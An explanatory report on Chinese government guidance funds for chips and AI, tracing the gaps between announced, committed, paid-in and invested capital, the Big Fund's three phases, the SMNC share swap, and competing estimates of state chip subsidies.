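# Chinese government guidance funds for AI and semiconductors: announced, raised and invested capital

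## How guidance funds raise money, and the shortfall measured in 2020

Government guidance funds are investment funds that Chinese central and local authorities set up to earn returns and to steer money into industries they favour, including semiconductors and artificial intelligence (AI). They partly replaced subsidies, tax breaks and cheap land, and provinces, cities and counties founded hundreds of them during the boom years of 2015 to 2018. In early 2020 the announced fundraising targets of all guidance funds totalled 11 trillion yuan, about 1.55 trillion US dollars. The money that investors hand over, or that companies receive, can be far less than the target.

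Chinese regulators now mostly call guidance funds "government investment funds". The current national rules, *关于加强政府投资基金布局规划和投向指导的工作办法（试行）* (2026), define them as funds that governments at any level set up with budget money, alone or with outside investors, to back chosen industries and new businesses through equity investment and similar market methods. National funds need approval from the State Council, China's cabinet, and draw on the central budget, while local funds draw on local budgets.

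### From announcement to investment

A guidance fund starts with a sponsor, which may be a ministry, a province, a city or a county. The sponsor chooses a purpose, such as building up a chip industry, sets a target size and commits part of that sum from its own budget. It then seeks the rest from other investors. According to *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021), a study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, most funds seek 70 to 80 percent of their money from outside investors. The Chinese term for this outside money is social capital. State-owned companies and state banks supply much of it, although many commentators take the term to mean private money. No private investor joined the first phase of the Big Fund, the national chip fund set up in 2014.

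Guidance funds are commonly limited partnerships, as private equity funds are elsewhere. A general partner chooses the investments and runs the fund day to day, while the limited partners supply money and share in the gains or losses. The general partner may be a company the sponsoring agency created for the purpose, a state-owned investment firm or an outside professional. To attract investors, sponsors sometimes give up part of their own return or agree to bear the investors' losses.

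Governments usually commit a sum at the outset and pay it in instalments as the investments proceed, according to *政府投资基金*, Lin and Tang's (2026) review of how these funds operate. Suppose a city announces a fund of 10 billion yuan and pledges 2 billion of it. A few years later, the fund might stand as follows.

| Stage | Meaning | Invented fund, billion yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Target size | What the fund says it intends to raise | 10 |
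| Registered capital | What investors have committed, as entered in the company registry | 6 |
| Paid-in capital | What investors have actually transferred | 3 |
| Invested capital | What the fund has put into companies, projects or other funds | 1 |

A newspaper could report this fund's "capital raised" as 6 billion (committed) or 3 billion (paid in), because people use the phrase for both. The city could advertise leverage of 5 (the fund's total size divided by the city's own contribution) when the commitments so far support only 3. Even the 1 billion at the bottom may not have reached a company yet.

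That depends on whether the fund invests directly or acts as a fund of funds, which buys into sub-funds that then choose the companies. Suppose the city's fund puts its 1 billion into sub-funds and holds 25 percent of each, within the ceiling of 20 to 30 percent that Lin and Tang describe as usual. The sub-funds then have 4 billion yuan, of which 3 billion comes from new investors. Adding the city fund's 3 billion in paid-in capital to the sub-funds' 4 billion gives 7 billion, although investors have paid in only 6 billion. Invested capital can be double-counted in the same way. Once the sub-funds have spent everything, the city's fund reports 1 billion invested and the sub-funds report 4 billion, for a total of 5 billion, but companies have received only 4 billion.

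Real chains of funds can be longer. In 2015 the central government set up the National Emerging Industry Venture Capital Guidance Fund with a target of 40 billion yuan. One of its main sub-funds, SDIC Chuanghe, raised around 18 billion yuan and put 4.5 billion into sub-funds of its own, according to Wei, Ang and Jia (2023), *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*. Money passed down the whole chain appears in the accounts of three funds. Some local governments now try to keep the chain short. Under the 2025 fund rules of Jiaxing, a city in Zhejiang province (*嘉兴市政府投资基金管理办法*), sub-funds should as a rule invest directly in projects.

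### Boom and slowdown

The first guidance fund was set up in 2002 in Beijing's Zhongguancun technology district. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency, introduced the term "guidance fund" three years later. Few other places set up funds for a decade, because local officials could attract companies faster with tax rebates, cheap land and subsidies. The State Council restricted these incentives in 2014, and according to Lin and Tang, local officials turned to guidance funds instead. The Finance Ministry issued a regulatory framework for the funds in 2015.

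The number of funds then grew very fast. The law firm 汉坤律师事务所 (Han Kun), in *市场化 GP*, counted 987 additional funds between 2012 and 2017 and a rise of 5.1 trillion yuan in their combined targets. Growth peaked in 2016, with more than 400 new funds and 2.99 trillion yuan in new targets. Nearly four in five of that year's funds belonged to cities, counties or districts. Imitation contributed to the growth. In 2019 Zero2IPO, a Chinese research firm that keeps the most widely used database on the country's venture capital, complained that many regions had followed the trend for AI funds despite having few AI companies nearby to invest in.

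Growth in guidance funds declined from 2018, as the economy slowed and new financial rules stopped banks from channelling money from wealth-management products into the funds through layers of intermediate products. Banks had been an important source of social capital, so the rules directly reduced fundraising.

### The 43 percent

Luong and colleagues' study, which CSET published in March 2021, uses only Chinese-language sources. They drew on hundreds of documents, mostly from late 2014 to late 2020, including policies, audit reports, press coverage, interviews and market research. They graded the sources by how closely each reflects the official position, and warned that an official source may still be inaccurate or incomplete. Their figures for the overall size of the sector come from Zero2IPO, which counted 1,741 guidance funds in the first quarter of 2020. The targets in the funds' registration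 documents totaled 11 trillion yuan, of which the funds had raised 4.76 trillion, or 43 percent.

Luong and colleagues do not specify whether "raised" means committed or paid in. A 2019 article in their notes suggests it means paid in, because the article's Chinese headline describes an earlier total of just over 4 trillion yuan as money "in place" (到位).

The 43 percent covers funds in all industries, so it would be a mistake to apply it to chip or AI funds. Luong and colleagues also generally follow a broad definition that includes public-private partnership funds. The figure comes from a single data firm and includes young funds that were still raising money, which are normally short of their targets. Large national funds dominate the ratio because it is based on total yuan rather than an average across funds. In 2019 the average national fund had a target of 64 billion yuan, sixteen times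 that of the average prefecture-level city fund. A typical city fund may therefore have raised much more or much less than 43 percent of its target.

The 4.76 trillion includes any money contributed by state-owned firms and banks, so it does not measure private interest. In 2018, auditors found that the government and provincial state-owned firms had supplied 80.52 percent of the capital in four provincial funds in Shandong. The ratio also does not measure invested capital, for which the audits provide the best evidence.

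### Idle money and late-stage bets

China's National Audit Office found in its report for 2014 that almost 40 billion yuan, or 84 percent of the venture money raised in 14 provinces since 2009, was still unused. Four of the provinces had never spent any. A later spot-check, published in 2018, found that 6 of 36 venture capital guidance funds in 11 provinces had never made an outside investment. The sample was small, and some of the six may have been new.

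Paid-in capital can also be put into investments unrelated to the fund's purpose. China Banking News, citing an audit, reported that the China PPP Fund, which the central government established in March 2016 for public-private partnerships, held 63.9 billion yuan in wealth-management products at the end of 2017. That was 88.7 percent of its paid-in capital, and most counts of money raised would include all of it.

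The audit for 2016 covered 235 funds in 16 provinces and gave a figure of 15 percent for social capital, which scholars have read in two ways. Luong and colleagues translate the finding as "only 15% of funds in place actually raised social capital", which would mean that about 200 of the 235 raised no outside money. Wei and colleagues take the 15 percent to be a share of the capital raised and call it private capital, though social capital normally includes money from state-owned firms. "Funds in place" is a common English rendering of a Chinese phrase for money received, so the second reading seems more likely, but the question is open. On either reading, these funds fell far short of the 70 to 80 percent that sponsors usually want from outside investors.

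Wei and colleagues interviewed a handful of people in Beijing who knew the funds, mostly investors. The interviewees said outside money was scarce because the best venture firms could raise money without government help and disliked the conditions attached to it. Many funds, for example, must invest a set share in their home region. One private equity executive said that governments in rich coastal provinces could raise up to 70 percent of a fund's target themselves, whereas some northern ones might contribute 10 percent and leave the fund manager to raise the rest. These are a few people's impressions, but they fit the regional pattern in the data, in which a larger share of funds reached their targets in the east and centre than in the west and north-east.

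The money the funds did invest went mainly to established companies. Luong and colleagues cite a 2018 breakdown in which 6.41 percent of investments were at the seed stage, 18.69 percent at the start-up stage, 42.30 percent in expanding companies and 31.21 percent in mature ones. Nearly three quarters went to firms past the stage at which private capital is hardest to find, though it is unclear whether the percentages are shares of deals or of yuan invested. Zero2IPO's figures for mid-2019 show a similar pattern, with venture capital funds making up 31.3 percent of all guidance funds by number but 8 percent by target size.

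### Better than subsidies?

Luong and colleagues still judged that guidance funds were very likely an improvement on direct state ownership and cash handouts. Under the older system, officials decided which companies got money, and this led to unspent budgets and favours for the well connected. A fund brings in managers with a stake in the outcome and investors who expect a return. It can also invest for the long term. The Beijing Science and Technology Innovation Fund, for example, has a life of 15 years, long enough for a laboratory result to become a product. Funds can also work alongside technology parks, talent schemes and other local support.

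The guidance fund model reportedly showed signs of working in some places. The manager of a large Shenzhen guidance fund said its sub-funds had invested over 90 billion yuan in 1,723 projects in 2018. The following year, the fund's managers published the names of 25 sub-funds they had removed and 12 they had cut back. Elsewhere, some local governments hired professional managers or relaxed their demands for local investment.

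The study argues from the funds' design and gives examples, but it does not compare similar companies under the two systems. Much of the testimony comes from officials and fund managers who had reason to speak well of the model. The evidence also shows how easily the design fails. Some sponsors guaranteed outside investors a minimum return, which turns an equity stake into a disguised loan and removes the discipline that was supposed to justify the fund. In a Zero2IPO survey, government finance or state-asset departments had the final say over investments in 29 percent of funds. Later research has not settled the matter. Lin and Tang list studies in which the funds raised productivity and innovation in the companies they backed, and others that found low returns or less entrepreneurship in fields the policy did not favour.

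Luong and colleagues proposed indicators for judging the funds later. They looked for smaller gaps between targets and capital raised, and between capital raised and capital invested. They also looked for more investors with no state ties, more early-stage investment, more funds returning over 1.5 times their capital, and governments willing to close funds that fail to raise or spend money. Few of the indicators have numerical thresholds, so they can show whether the funds are improving but not whether they have succeeded.

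One of them was an effective, standard system for evaluating fund management. The NDRC had already issued criteria in 2018 that gave half the weight to policy goals. In January 2026 the NDRC released trial rules for evaluating where funds put their money, according to the People's Government of Hunan Province's *China Issues Government Investment Fund Evaluation Rules* (2026). It is too early to know whether these rules change how managers behave.

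### Has the gap narrowed?

Later counts do not settle it, because each measures something different.

| Date | Source | Funds | Target size, trillion yuan | Other amount, trillion yuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | Zero2IPO, in Luong and colleagues | 1,741 | 11 | 4.76 raised |
| End of 2021 | Zero2IPO, in Wei and colleagues | 1,849 | 10.18 | none given |
| End of 2024 | Lin and Tang | over 2,000 | none given | over 8 committed |
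| End of 2024 | ChinaVenture, in Lin and Tang | 1,627 | none given | 3.35, basis not stated |

Dividing the 8 trillion of 2024 by the 11 trillion sought in 2020 gives more than 70 percent, but this is not a reliable measure of how much of their targets funds now raise. The targets of 2024 are unknown, and the 8 trillion consists of commitments, while the 4.76 trillion was probably paid-in money. In Zero2IPO's data, the total target fell between 2020 and 2021 as the number of funds rose, so the two counts may not cover the same set. ChinaVenture, a rival research firm, gives a total of less than half the 8 trillion. The newest Zero2IPO figure, which Lin and Tang used for their own dataset, is a count of over 1,900 funds with a company registration at the end of 2025, with no capital total. Press totals are vaguer. *China Proposes Negative List for Gov't-Backed Funds to Prevent Misguided Investments*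 (Chen, 2025) put the sector at nearly 10 trillion yuan without specifying what the number measures.

The figures for 2021 are the most informative because Wei and colleagues looked at individual funds. Only 480 of the 1,849 funds (26 percent) had reached their target, and more than 61 percent were still raising money. The database showed at least one investment in a company or sub-fund for 633 funds (34 percent). It depends on public records and may miss some deals, but the shortfall is too large for missing deals to explain all of it. One of the funds with no recorded investment was a big-data fund in the south-western city of Guiyang. In 2016 its founders hoped to attract 100 to 150 billion yuan of investment, but five years later the database still showed no investments by the fund.

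Wei and colleagues found that the share of funds completing their fundraising began to recover after 2018. They attribute part of the recovery to the closure of weak funds. In 2021, Shenzhen closed 19 inactive sub-funds and took back 5.72 billion yuan it had committed to them. Such closures narrow the gap between target and raised capital without bringing in new money.

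## The first two Big Funds and total state support for chips, 2014 to 2023

The China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, opened its first phase in 2014 with 138.7 billion yuan and its second in 2019 with 204.1 billion. *China is ‘doubling down’ on local chip development* (Lim, 2024) describes both sums as money raised. It uses the same word for the 344 billion yuan of phase III, although it appeared only four days after the registration date Daily Sabah gives for that fund, so "raised" probably means committed. The figures do not show how much investors had paid in, or when.

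Conversion into dollars adds another error. *Lessons for Europe from China's quest for semiconductor self-reliance* (2022), a policy brief from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, values phase II at 35 billion dollars, whereas Lim values it at 28.7 billion. Bruegel's figure implies an exchange rate of 5.8 yuan to the dollar, but the actual rate in 2019 was about 7. Bruegel's total for the two phases is 56 billion dollars, and Lim's is 48 billion.

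### Who supplied the money

According to Bruegel, the Finance Ministry supplied 36 percent of phase I's capital and China Development Bank, a state policy bank, supplied 22 percent. Bruegel puts the share of private firms at less than 1 percent. *China's semiconductor subsidies in comparative perspective* (Sauvage and Steidl, 2022) also places China Tobacco, China Mobile and E-Town Capital, an investment company of the Beijing city government, in the ownership structure around the fund.

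As much as 64 percent of phase I, everything except the Finance Ministry's share, could count as social capital, but almost all of that money came from other parts of the state. The fund could therefore raise its capital without persuading private investors that Chinese chipmaking would be profitable.

Phase II had similar backers. Shanghai Guosheng, an investment company owned by the Shanghai government, held 7 percent, more than E-Town. Private firms again supplied less than 1 percent. The fund invited foreign investors, but none had joined by the time of Bruegel's brief.

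### Where the money went

Bruegel estimates that 67 percent of phase I went into foundries, the factories that make chips, and the rest into design, assembly, equipment and materials. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American chip companies' trade body, gives a similar split for the national fund as a whole. It reported in *Taking Stock of China's Semiconductor Industry* (2021) that 69.7 percent of the 39 billion dollars invested by then had gone into front-end manufacturing, the stage at which factories build circuits on silicon wafers.

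The 39 billion figure is less plausible than the percentage. Even if phase I had invested all its capital, phase II would have needed to invest about two thirds of its own in under two years. It may have invested that fast, or the SIA may have included investments that the fund had promised but not yet made.

Four companies stand out among the early recipients of state equity: Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest chipmaker; Hua Hong, a smaller rival; JCET, which assembles and tests chips; and Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-controlled group that bought two leading chip designers and then moved into memory factories. Bruegel puts the four companies' combined equity funding at about 10 billion dollars, slightly less than half the size of phase I of the Big Fund. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's largest memory chipmaker, also received state money.

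The fund took part in takeovers and joint ventures too. In 2015 it helped JCET buy STATS ChipPAC, a Singaporean assembly company. It later put 1 billion dollars into a Shanghai foundry that SMIC built with the local government to make 14-nanometre chips. (The nanometre label denotes a manufacturing generation, and smaller numbers are more advanced.)

The fund was officially meant to remain a minority investor, but several minority stakes can add up to state control. The state's share of SMIC rose from below 15 percent in 2004 to over 45 percent in 2018. Bruegel attributes much of the increase to both Big Funds, although the second did not exist until 2019. Sayari, a corporate-data company, traces the fund's direct and indirect holdings to more than 3,000 companies, including some in industries unrelated to chips, such as real estate. That count is weak evidence of what the fund's managers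 chose, because an indirect holding can come with any company the fund part-owns.

### Technology, market share and failures

Chinese chipmaking advanced further than critics in 2022 had expected. In November 2022, Bruegel concluded that China's chip fabrication was still limited to mature technologies. Less than a year later, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre SMIC processor, which surprised analysts and the American government because export controls were supposed to prevent it. YMTC was on course to challenge the leading American and South Korean memory makers until Washington put it on a trade blacklist in December 2022.

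Chinese chipmakers remained far behind the leaders. *The Power of Innovation*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) (Kennedy, 2026), calls the Chinese chip drive a "disruptive failure" at the leading edge. Tom's Hardware's *China has spent 3.6 times more than the US on chipmaking subsidies* relays the report's evidence: SMIC trails the Taiwanese leader TSMC by at least two or three generations, and its reported yields, the share of chips that work, are 25 to 46 percent for its 7-nanometre process and as low as 20 percent for 5-nanometre. Part of the gap reflects SMIC's lack of access to the most advanced lithography machines, made by the Dutch company ASML. Export controls keep these machines out of China, so SMIC could not have bought them even with more money from the fund.

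The original aim was self-sufficiency, but the common statistics measure Chinese companies' share of the world market, not the share of chips used in China that come from Chinese factories. Companies headquartered in China account for 4.5 percent of world chip shipments, against more than 50 percent for American ones, and SMIC has about 6 percent of world foundry production. Bruegel judged in 2022 that reliance on foreign chips, especially advanced ones, continued "unabated".

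China did best in assembly, the least demanding stage, where JCET became the world's third-largest company with 14 percent of the market. China's share of chip design grew from 5 percent in 2010 to 15 percent in 2019, but Bruegel credits private companies for much of that. It is hard to say how much of this the fund caused, partly because American sanctions also gave Chinese buyers a reason to switch to domestic suppliers.

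Unigroup, which built memory factories with the Big Fund and local governments, defaulted on bonds worth $3.6 billion. Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC) closed in June 2021 without having produced any chips commercially, after fraud and mismanagement left it with a large financial shortfall. Bruegel and Lim name local government in Wuhan as HSMC's backer, although accounts of the Big Fund's record often include the company. Bruegel puts the district government's support at $1.2 billion.

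In 2022, China's anti-corruption agency announced investigations of the head of the Big Fund and the chief executive of the company that managed its investments. In March 2024, prosecutors indicted the chief executive for bribery. The case casts doubt on how the managers chose investments, but it does not show how much money the fund lost.

### SMIC's Beijing subsidiary: an exit without cash

An investment fund eventually has to convert its stakes into cash. The largest recent test of this involved Semiconductor Manufacturing North China (SMNC), a Beijing foundry company founded in 2013. SMIC owned 51 percent of SMNC, the Big Fund owned 32 percent, and four other investors, including investment vehicles of the Beijing city government, owned the remaining 17 percent.

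TrendForce's *SMIC Announced Two Massive Capital Investment* (2026) identifies the seller as phase I. That fits Sauvage and Steidl's ownership chart, which links the national fund to SMNC using data mostly from 2018, the year before phase II began.

SMIC agreed in September 2025 to buy out all five minority holders and settled the price in December. It would pay entirely in new shares, priced at 74.2 yuan each according to Caixin Global (2025). SMIC's filing to the Hong Kong stock exchange, *Discloseable Transaction and Connected Transaction*, contains the remaining figures.

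| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Appraised value of all of SMNC | 82.86 billion yuan |
| Value of the Big Fund's 32 percent | 26.51 billion yuan |
| Book value of the same 32 percent | 13.38 billion yuan |
| New SMIC shares for the Big Fund | 357 million |
| Big Fund's holding in SMIC before the deal | 4.79 percent |
| Big Fund's holding in SMIC after the deal | 8.66 percent |

The book value in the table is 32 percent of SMNC's net assets (assets minus debts), which were 41.8 billion yuan in August 2025. The fund received almost twice the book value, but this does not mean it doubled its money, because book value is not what the fund paid for its shares. The filing does not state the original cost, so the fund's profit and annual return cannot be calculated from it.

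A review committee of the Shanghai Stock Exchange approved the deal on 11 May 2026, according to Yicai's *SMIC Gets First Regulatory Nod for Largest M&A in China's Wafer Foundry* (2026). Cao (2026) reported its completion on 25 June in the *South China Morning Post*. The deal made the Big Fund SMIC's third-largest shareholder.

The fund swapped all its shares in SMNC, an unlisted subsidiary of SMIC, for shares in SMIC, which are listed and easier to sell. It received no cash. If SMIC's share price fell 10% below the issue price, the new shares would lose 2.65 billion yuan in value. The appraisers had valued SMNC by comparing it with listed companies, so the price also reflected how highly investors valued chip shares in August 2025.

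The state was on both sides of the sale, as a large shareholder in SMIC and as the owner of the main sellers. Hong Kong's listing rules gave other shareholders some protection by requiring a vote of independent shareholders, from which the sellers had to abstain. The deal diluted the combined stake of shareholders who were neither part of it nor connected to SMIC from 78.63 percent of the company to 73.59 percent. In return, SMIC gained full ownership of SMNC.

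The Big Fund provided no new finance in the deal, although Cao writes that the deal shows how Beijing still relies on the fund to finance the expansion of the chip industry. Adding the fund's 26.51 billion yuan of new SMIC shares to the money it originally put into SMNC would count the same investment twice.

### How much of an equity stake is a subsidy?

Besides the Big Fund, state support for chipmakers includes grants, tax relief, cheap loans from state banks and cheap land. Under the tax rules that Bruegel describes, established companies able to make chips at 28 nanometres or below could pay no corporate income tax for up to ten years. To add up these forms of support, researchers need a common measure of what each is worth to the company.

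*Measuring distortions in international markets*, a 2019 study by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), was the most careful early attempt to measure state support for chips. It examined 21 large chip companies from 2014 to 2018. Four were Chinese (SMIC, Hua Hong, JCET and Unigroup), and the others included Intel, Samsung and TSMC. The 21 companies accounted for about two thirds of the world market, according to TechNode (2019).

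The OECD counted the value of grants and tax breaks directly. For a loan, it counted the saving compared with market terms, not the amount borrowed. If a company borrows 10 billion yuan at 3 percent when a commercial bank would have charged 5 percent, the support is 200 million yuan a year. Support through equity is harder to measure because shares have no contractual interest rate, so the OECD looked for companies in which governments had invested and which consistently earned less than private investors would demand.

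A later OECD paper, *Quantifying the Role of State Enterprises in Industrial Subsidies*, distinguishes two ways in which state equity can subsidize a company. The state can give a one-off benefit by buying shares on terms that a private investor would refuse. It can also give continuing support by accepting low returns for years afterwards.

Suppose a guidance fund pays 10 billion yuan for a fifth of a chipmaker. If private investors would have paid 8 billion for the same shares, the one-off subsidy is 2 billion. If 10 billion was a fair price but the fund accepts a return of 4 percent a year when private investors would require 10, the support is 0.6 billion a year, or 3 billion over five years. When both apply, adding the two amounts can double-count support, because overpaying for shares lowers later returns. The subsidy approaches the full 10 billion only if the shares were worth almost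 nothing when the fund bought them.

In all these cases the fund still owns a fifth of the company, whereas a grant of 10 billion would have left it with nothing to sell. The SMNC stake shows how large the difference between an investment and a grant can become. An investment that produced a valuable stake may still have involved a subsidy, depending on whether private investors would have accepted the same price, risk and wait.

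Using this method, the OECD found that the 21 companies received more than 50 billion dollars in total support over five years. Sauvage and Steidl of the OECD estimate that cheap loans and below-market equity made up one third of it. The total includes support for American, European, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese companies as well as Chinese ones, so it is not an estimate of Chinese spending. But Chinese companies received 86 percent of the below-market equity, TechNode reports, and SMIC's total support exceeded 40 percent of its revenue. The four Chinese companies had profit margins below the average of the other 17, even as their assets grew.

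The method is precise about the companies it covers and silent about the rest. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, objects that it captures only a small slice of Chinese public investment, because unlisted companies rarely publish the accounts it requires. (ChinaTalk counts two Chinese companies in the sample, but the OECD's list has four.)

### The larger totals

Most of the bigger numbers in circulation come from adding up money at face value.

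| Source | Period | What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | 2014–18 | Support to 21 chip companies worldwide | Over $50 billion |
| SIA, 2021 | To 2021 | National and local chip funds | $73 billion |
| SIA, 2021 | To 2021 | Chinese grants, equity investments and cheap loans | Over $50 billion |
| Bruegel, 2022 | 2014–20 | Chinese support; the description varies | Up to $150 billion |
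| Kennedy, 2026 | 2014–23 | Chinese industrial policy spending on chips | $142 billion |

The SIA's total of $73 billion combines the national fund with $25 billion announced by more than 15 local chip funds. Subtracting the local money leaves $48 billion, which matches the capital of the two Big Funds at Lim's exchange rates, not the $39 billion that the SIA says the national fund had invested. The total therefore adds capital raised to capital announced, and it includes some money twice if the national fund invested in any of the local funds.

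The SIA also mentions more than 50 billion dollars of other support, including equity investments. This figure is separate from the OECD's, though similar in size. Adding it to the 73 billion may count stakes that the chip funds bought twice, once as fund capital and again as equity.

Bruegel's $150 billion figure is even less clear. The brief describes it once as money China has spent since 2015 and elsewhere as money the national and local funds might have channelled to the industry from 2014 to 2020. By Bruegel's own figures, the funds had about $81 billion, so they alone cannot account for the $150 billion. Adding the SIA's $50 billion of other support brings the total to only $131 billion.

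The most-quoted recent total, 142 billion dollars for 2014 to 2023, appears in Kennedy's report and comes from a chart by Boston Consulting Group and the SIA. Tom's Hardware compares it with 39 billion dollars in the United States to get the "3.6 times" in its headline. The American figure is money committed, and most payments under the American chip subsidy law of 2022 fall after the period ends, so the ratio is a poor measure of what each government had paid by 2023. The SIA also represents American chipmakers, which have an interest in showing that foreign rivals receive a lot of help. In its comments to the US trade representative, the SIA (2025) counts forced technology transfers as a kind of Chinese support, which no dollar total measures well.

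### The newest estimate, and a dissent

In June 2026 the OECD reported new results from its database of subsidies to large manufacturers. Subsidies to chip companies based in China reached nearly 10 percent of their revenue in 2021 and 2022, while the world average for the industry from 2005 to 2024 was just over 2 percent. These figures cover grants, income-tax relief and cheap loans. They exclude below-market equity, which the OECD is still working to add, so they omit any subsidy in the Big Fund's investments.

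The data may also understate support because many Chinese companies that once published detailed lists of their grants now report a single total under "other income".

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the report as "one-sided and arbitrary". According to Li, the ministry argued that the OECD's definition of a subsidy has no unified standard and departs from the World Trade Organization consensus. It also accused the OECD of crediting subsidies alone for Chinese companies' growing market share. That accusation is overstated, since the OECD attributes almost 60 percent of the gains to subsidies across all the industries it studied. The complaint about definitions has more merit, since Sauvage and Steidl themselves say that measuring cheap loans and low equity returns requires a commonly agreed benchmark. A different benchmark would produce a different subsidy estimate.

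Economists also disagree about whether China's support is unusually large. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026) find in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* that it is comparable to other countries' support once they allow for the size of China's market. They searched a database of government policies from 2010 to 2022 and, separately, estimated subsidies from chipmakers' costs between 2004 and 2019. In those estimates, a subsidy is the part of a country's production cost advantage that wages, technology, experience and other known factors could not explain.

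Much of the conflict with the OECD comes from whether support is compared with the size of the chip market or with chipmakers' sales. China is a huge market for chips, but its chipmakers have small revenues by world standards, so the same support can look ordinary relative to the market and enormous relative to the companies' sales. Goldberg and colleagues also acknowledge that the policy database omits most Chinese financial support, with the 2014 Big Fund as an exception. Their cost estimates do not depend on that database, but they look for subsidies that make each additional chip cheaper to produce. They may therefore miss money that helps a company build a factory, as much of the Big Fund's did.

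## Big Fund III and the national AI fund, 2024 to 2026

None of these estimates includes the third phase of the Big Fund, which was incorporated on 24 May 2024 with registered capital of 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion), slightly more than the first two phases combined. In January 2025 it committed 60 billion yuan of that capital to a new national AI fund, though press reports often present the two funds' capital as separate.

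### Nineteen shareholders, all state-owned

TechNode lists the main shareholders' percentages from the company registry. Multiplying each by 344 billion gives the sum the shareholder has committed.

| Shareholder | Share, percent | Commitment, billion yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Finance | 17.44 | 60.0 |
| China Development Bank Capital | 10.47 | 36.0 |
| Shanghai Guosheng Group | 8.72 | 30.0 |
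| Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC) | 6.25 | 21.5 |
| Agricultural Bank of China | 6.25 | 21.5 |
| Bank of China | 6.25 | 21.5 |
| China Construction Bank | 6.25 | 21.5 |
| Bank of Communications | 5.81 | 20.0 |
| Eleven others | 32.56 | 112.0 |

The other eleven investors include a sixth large state bank. MNI's *China Establishes National Fund For Integrated Circuit* (2024) puts the six banks' combined pledges at 114 billion yuan, which leaves 8 billion for the sixth after the other five banks' pledges. The six banks together hold a third of the fund, and the Finance Ministry holds about a sixth, down from 36 percent in phase I.

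ICBC's board approved its stake in November 2023, almost six months before the public learned of it. In its *Announcement on External Investment*, the bank says it is using its own capital, so the stake does not draw on the wealth-management money that regulators kept out of guidance funds after 2018. It describes the investment as a way to serve the real economy and meet the responsibilities of a big bank, and gives no expected return.

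According to ICBC, the fund aims to guide social capital into the chip industry, across the whole production chain. TrendForce (2024) describes the aim as using public money to attract private capital under a 15-year plan. Caixin Global's *China Piles $47.5 Billion Into ‘Big Fund III’ to Boost Chip Development* (2024) reports that all 19 investors in the fund itself are state-owned. Even so, 83 percent of the total could count as social capital, compared with 64 percent in phase I.

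Caixin Global names Sino IC Capital as the Big Fund's manager. China Development Bank owns 45 percent of Sino IC Capital, and the bank's group is also a large investor in phase III. When phase III launched, Taipei Times reported that the Big Fund was considering at least two institutions to invest the new capital.

### Ten years to pay

ICBC and China Construction Bank each disclosed that they have ten years from the fund's registration, until May 2034, to pay in 21.5 billion yuan. If all 19 shareholders have the same term, the fund would receive an average of 34.4 billion yuan a year, or about 4.75 billion dollars, compared with the headline total of 47.5 billion dollars. The banks did not specify yearly instalments, so the fund could collect most of the money early or late in that period.

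The ten-year payment period may also have changed. China's revised Company Law, which took effect five weeks after the fund registered, generally requires shareholders to pay in their capital much sooner. ICBC warned that its payment arrangement would need official approval under the new law.

Taipei Times, however, citing the company database Tianyancha, reported when the fund was days old that the Finance Ministry had "paid-in capital of 60 billion yuan", which is the ministry's entire commitment. The ministry could have paid it all at once, but the report more likely mislabeled committed capital as paid-in.

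The 344 billion yuan is still a firmer figure than the 11 trillion yuan in CSET's study, which added up fundraising targets. Big Fund III's named investors have signed an agreement on what each owes, so its capital doesn't need to be discounted for failed fundraising. It is unclear when the investors will pay and how fast the money will reach companies.

### The sub-funds

Big Fund III has worked mainly as a fund of funds. As of January 2026 it had not bought a direct stake in any chip company, according to TrendForce's *China’s Big Fund Phase III Backs IC Substrate Maker AKM Meadville* (2026), and its sub-funds had made only a few investments.

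| Sub-fund | Capital, billion yuan | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Guotou Jixin | 71 | Chipmaking equipment and materials |
| Huaxin Dingxin | About 90 (inferred) | Advanced packaging and chip designs |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 60.06 | AI |

Guotou Jixin was founded in December 2024. Big Fund III supplies 99.9 percent of Guotou Jixin's capital, according to TrendForce's *China’s “Big Fund III” Invested RMB 450 Million in Semiconductor Equipment* (2025).

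The figure for Huaxin Dingxin is an inference. Li's *China's Big Fund Phase 3* reported that Big Fund III had launched with an investment of 160 billion yuan, far more than any known set of company deals adds up to. That sum probably represents the money for the two chip sub-funds, and subtracting Guotou Jixin's 71 billion leaves about 90 billion for Huaxin Dingxin. If so, the three sub-funds account for about 220 billion yuan, nearly two thirds of Big Fund III's capital.

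The shareholders probably still have to pay in much of this money. If they were paying at an even pace over ten years, they would have transferred about 86 billion yuan by late November 2026, but Guotou Jixin and the AI fund alone have 131 billion in capital. Either the shareholders are paying much faster than the deadline requires, or part of the sub-funds' capital has also been promised but not yet paid.

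Big Fund III's first publicly known investment in a company came in September 2025, 16 months after the fund registered, when Guotou Jixin agreed to put up to 450 million yuan into Piotech Jianke. Piotech Jianke, a subsidiary of the equipment maker Piotech, develops machines for stacking chips and bonding them together. In the first half of 2025 it had revenue of 1.15 million yuan and a net loss of 37.5 million yuan. Guidance funds don't usually choose such young businesses, though backing them is closer to the funds' purpose. By January 2026 Guotou Jixin had also invested in Nantong Crystal, Quartecs and AKM Meadville, which makes the boards that chips sit on inside their packages.

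### A turn towards AI chips?

TrendForce's *China's Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (August 2026) reported that the fund was moving away from chip factories and towards advanced packaging, equipment and materials, and AI chips. Advanced packaging joins several chips closely enough that they work almost as one. TrendForce took the claim from ijiwei, a Chinese chip-industry news site, which inferred it from the sub-funds' deals. TrendForce cites no policy document or statement from the fund.

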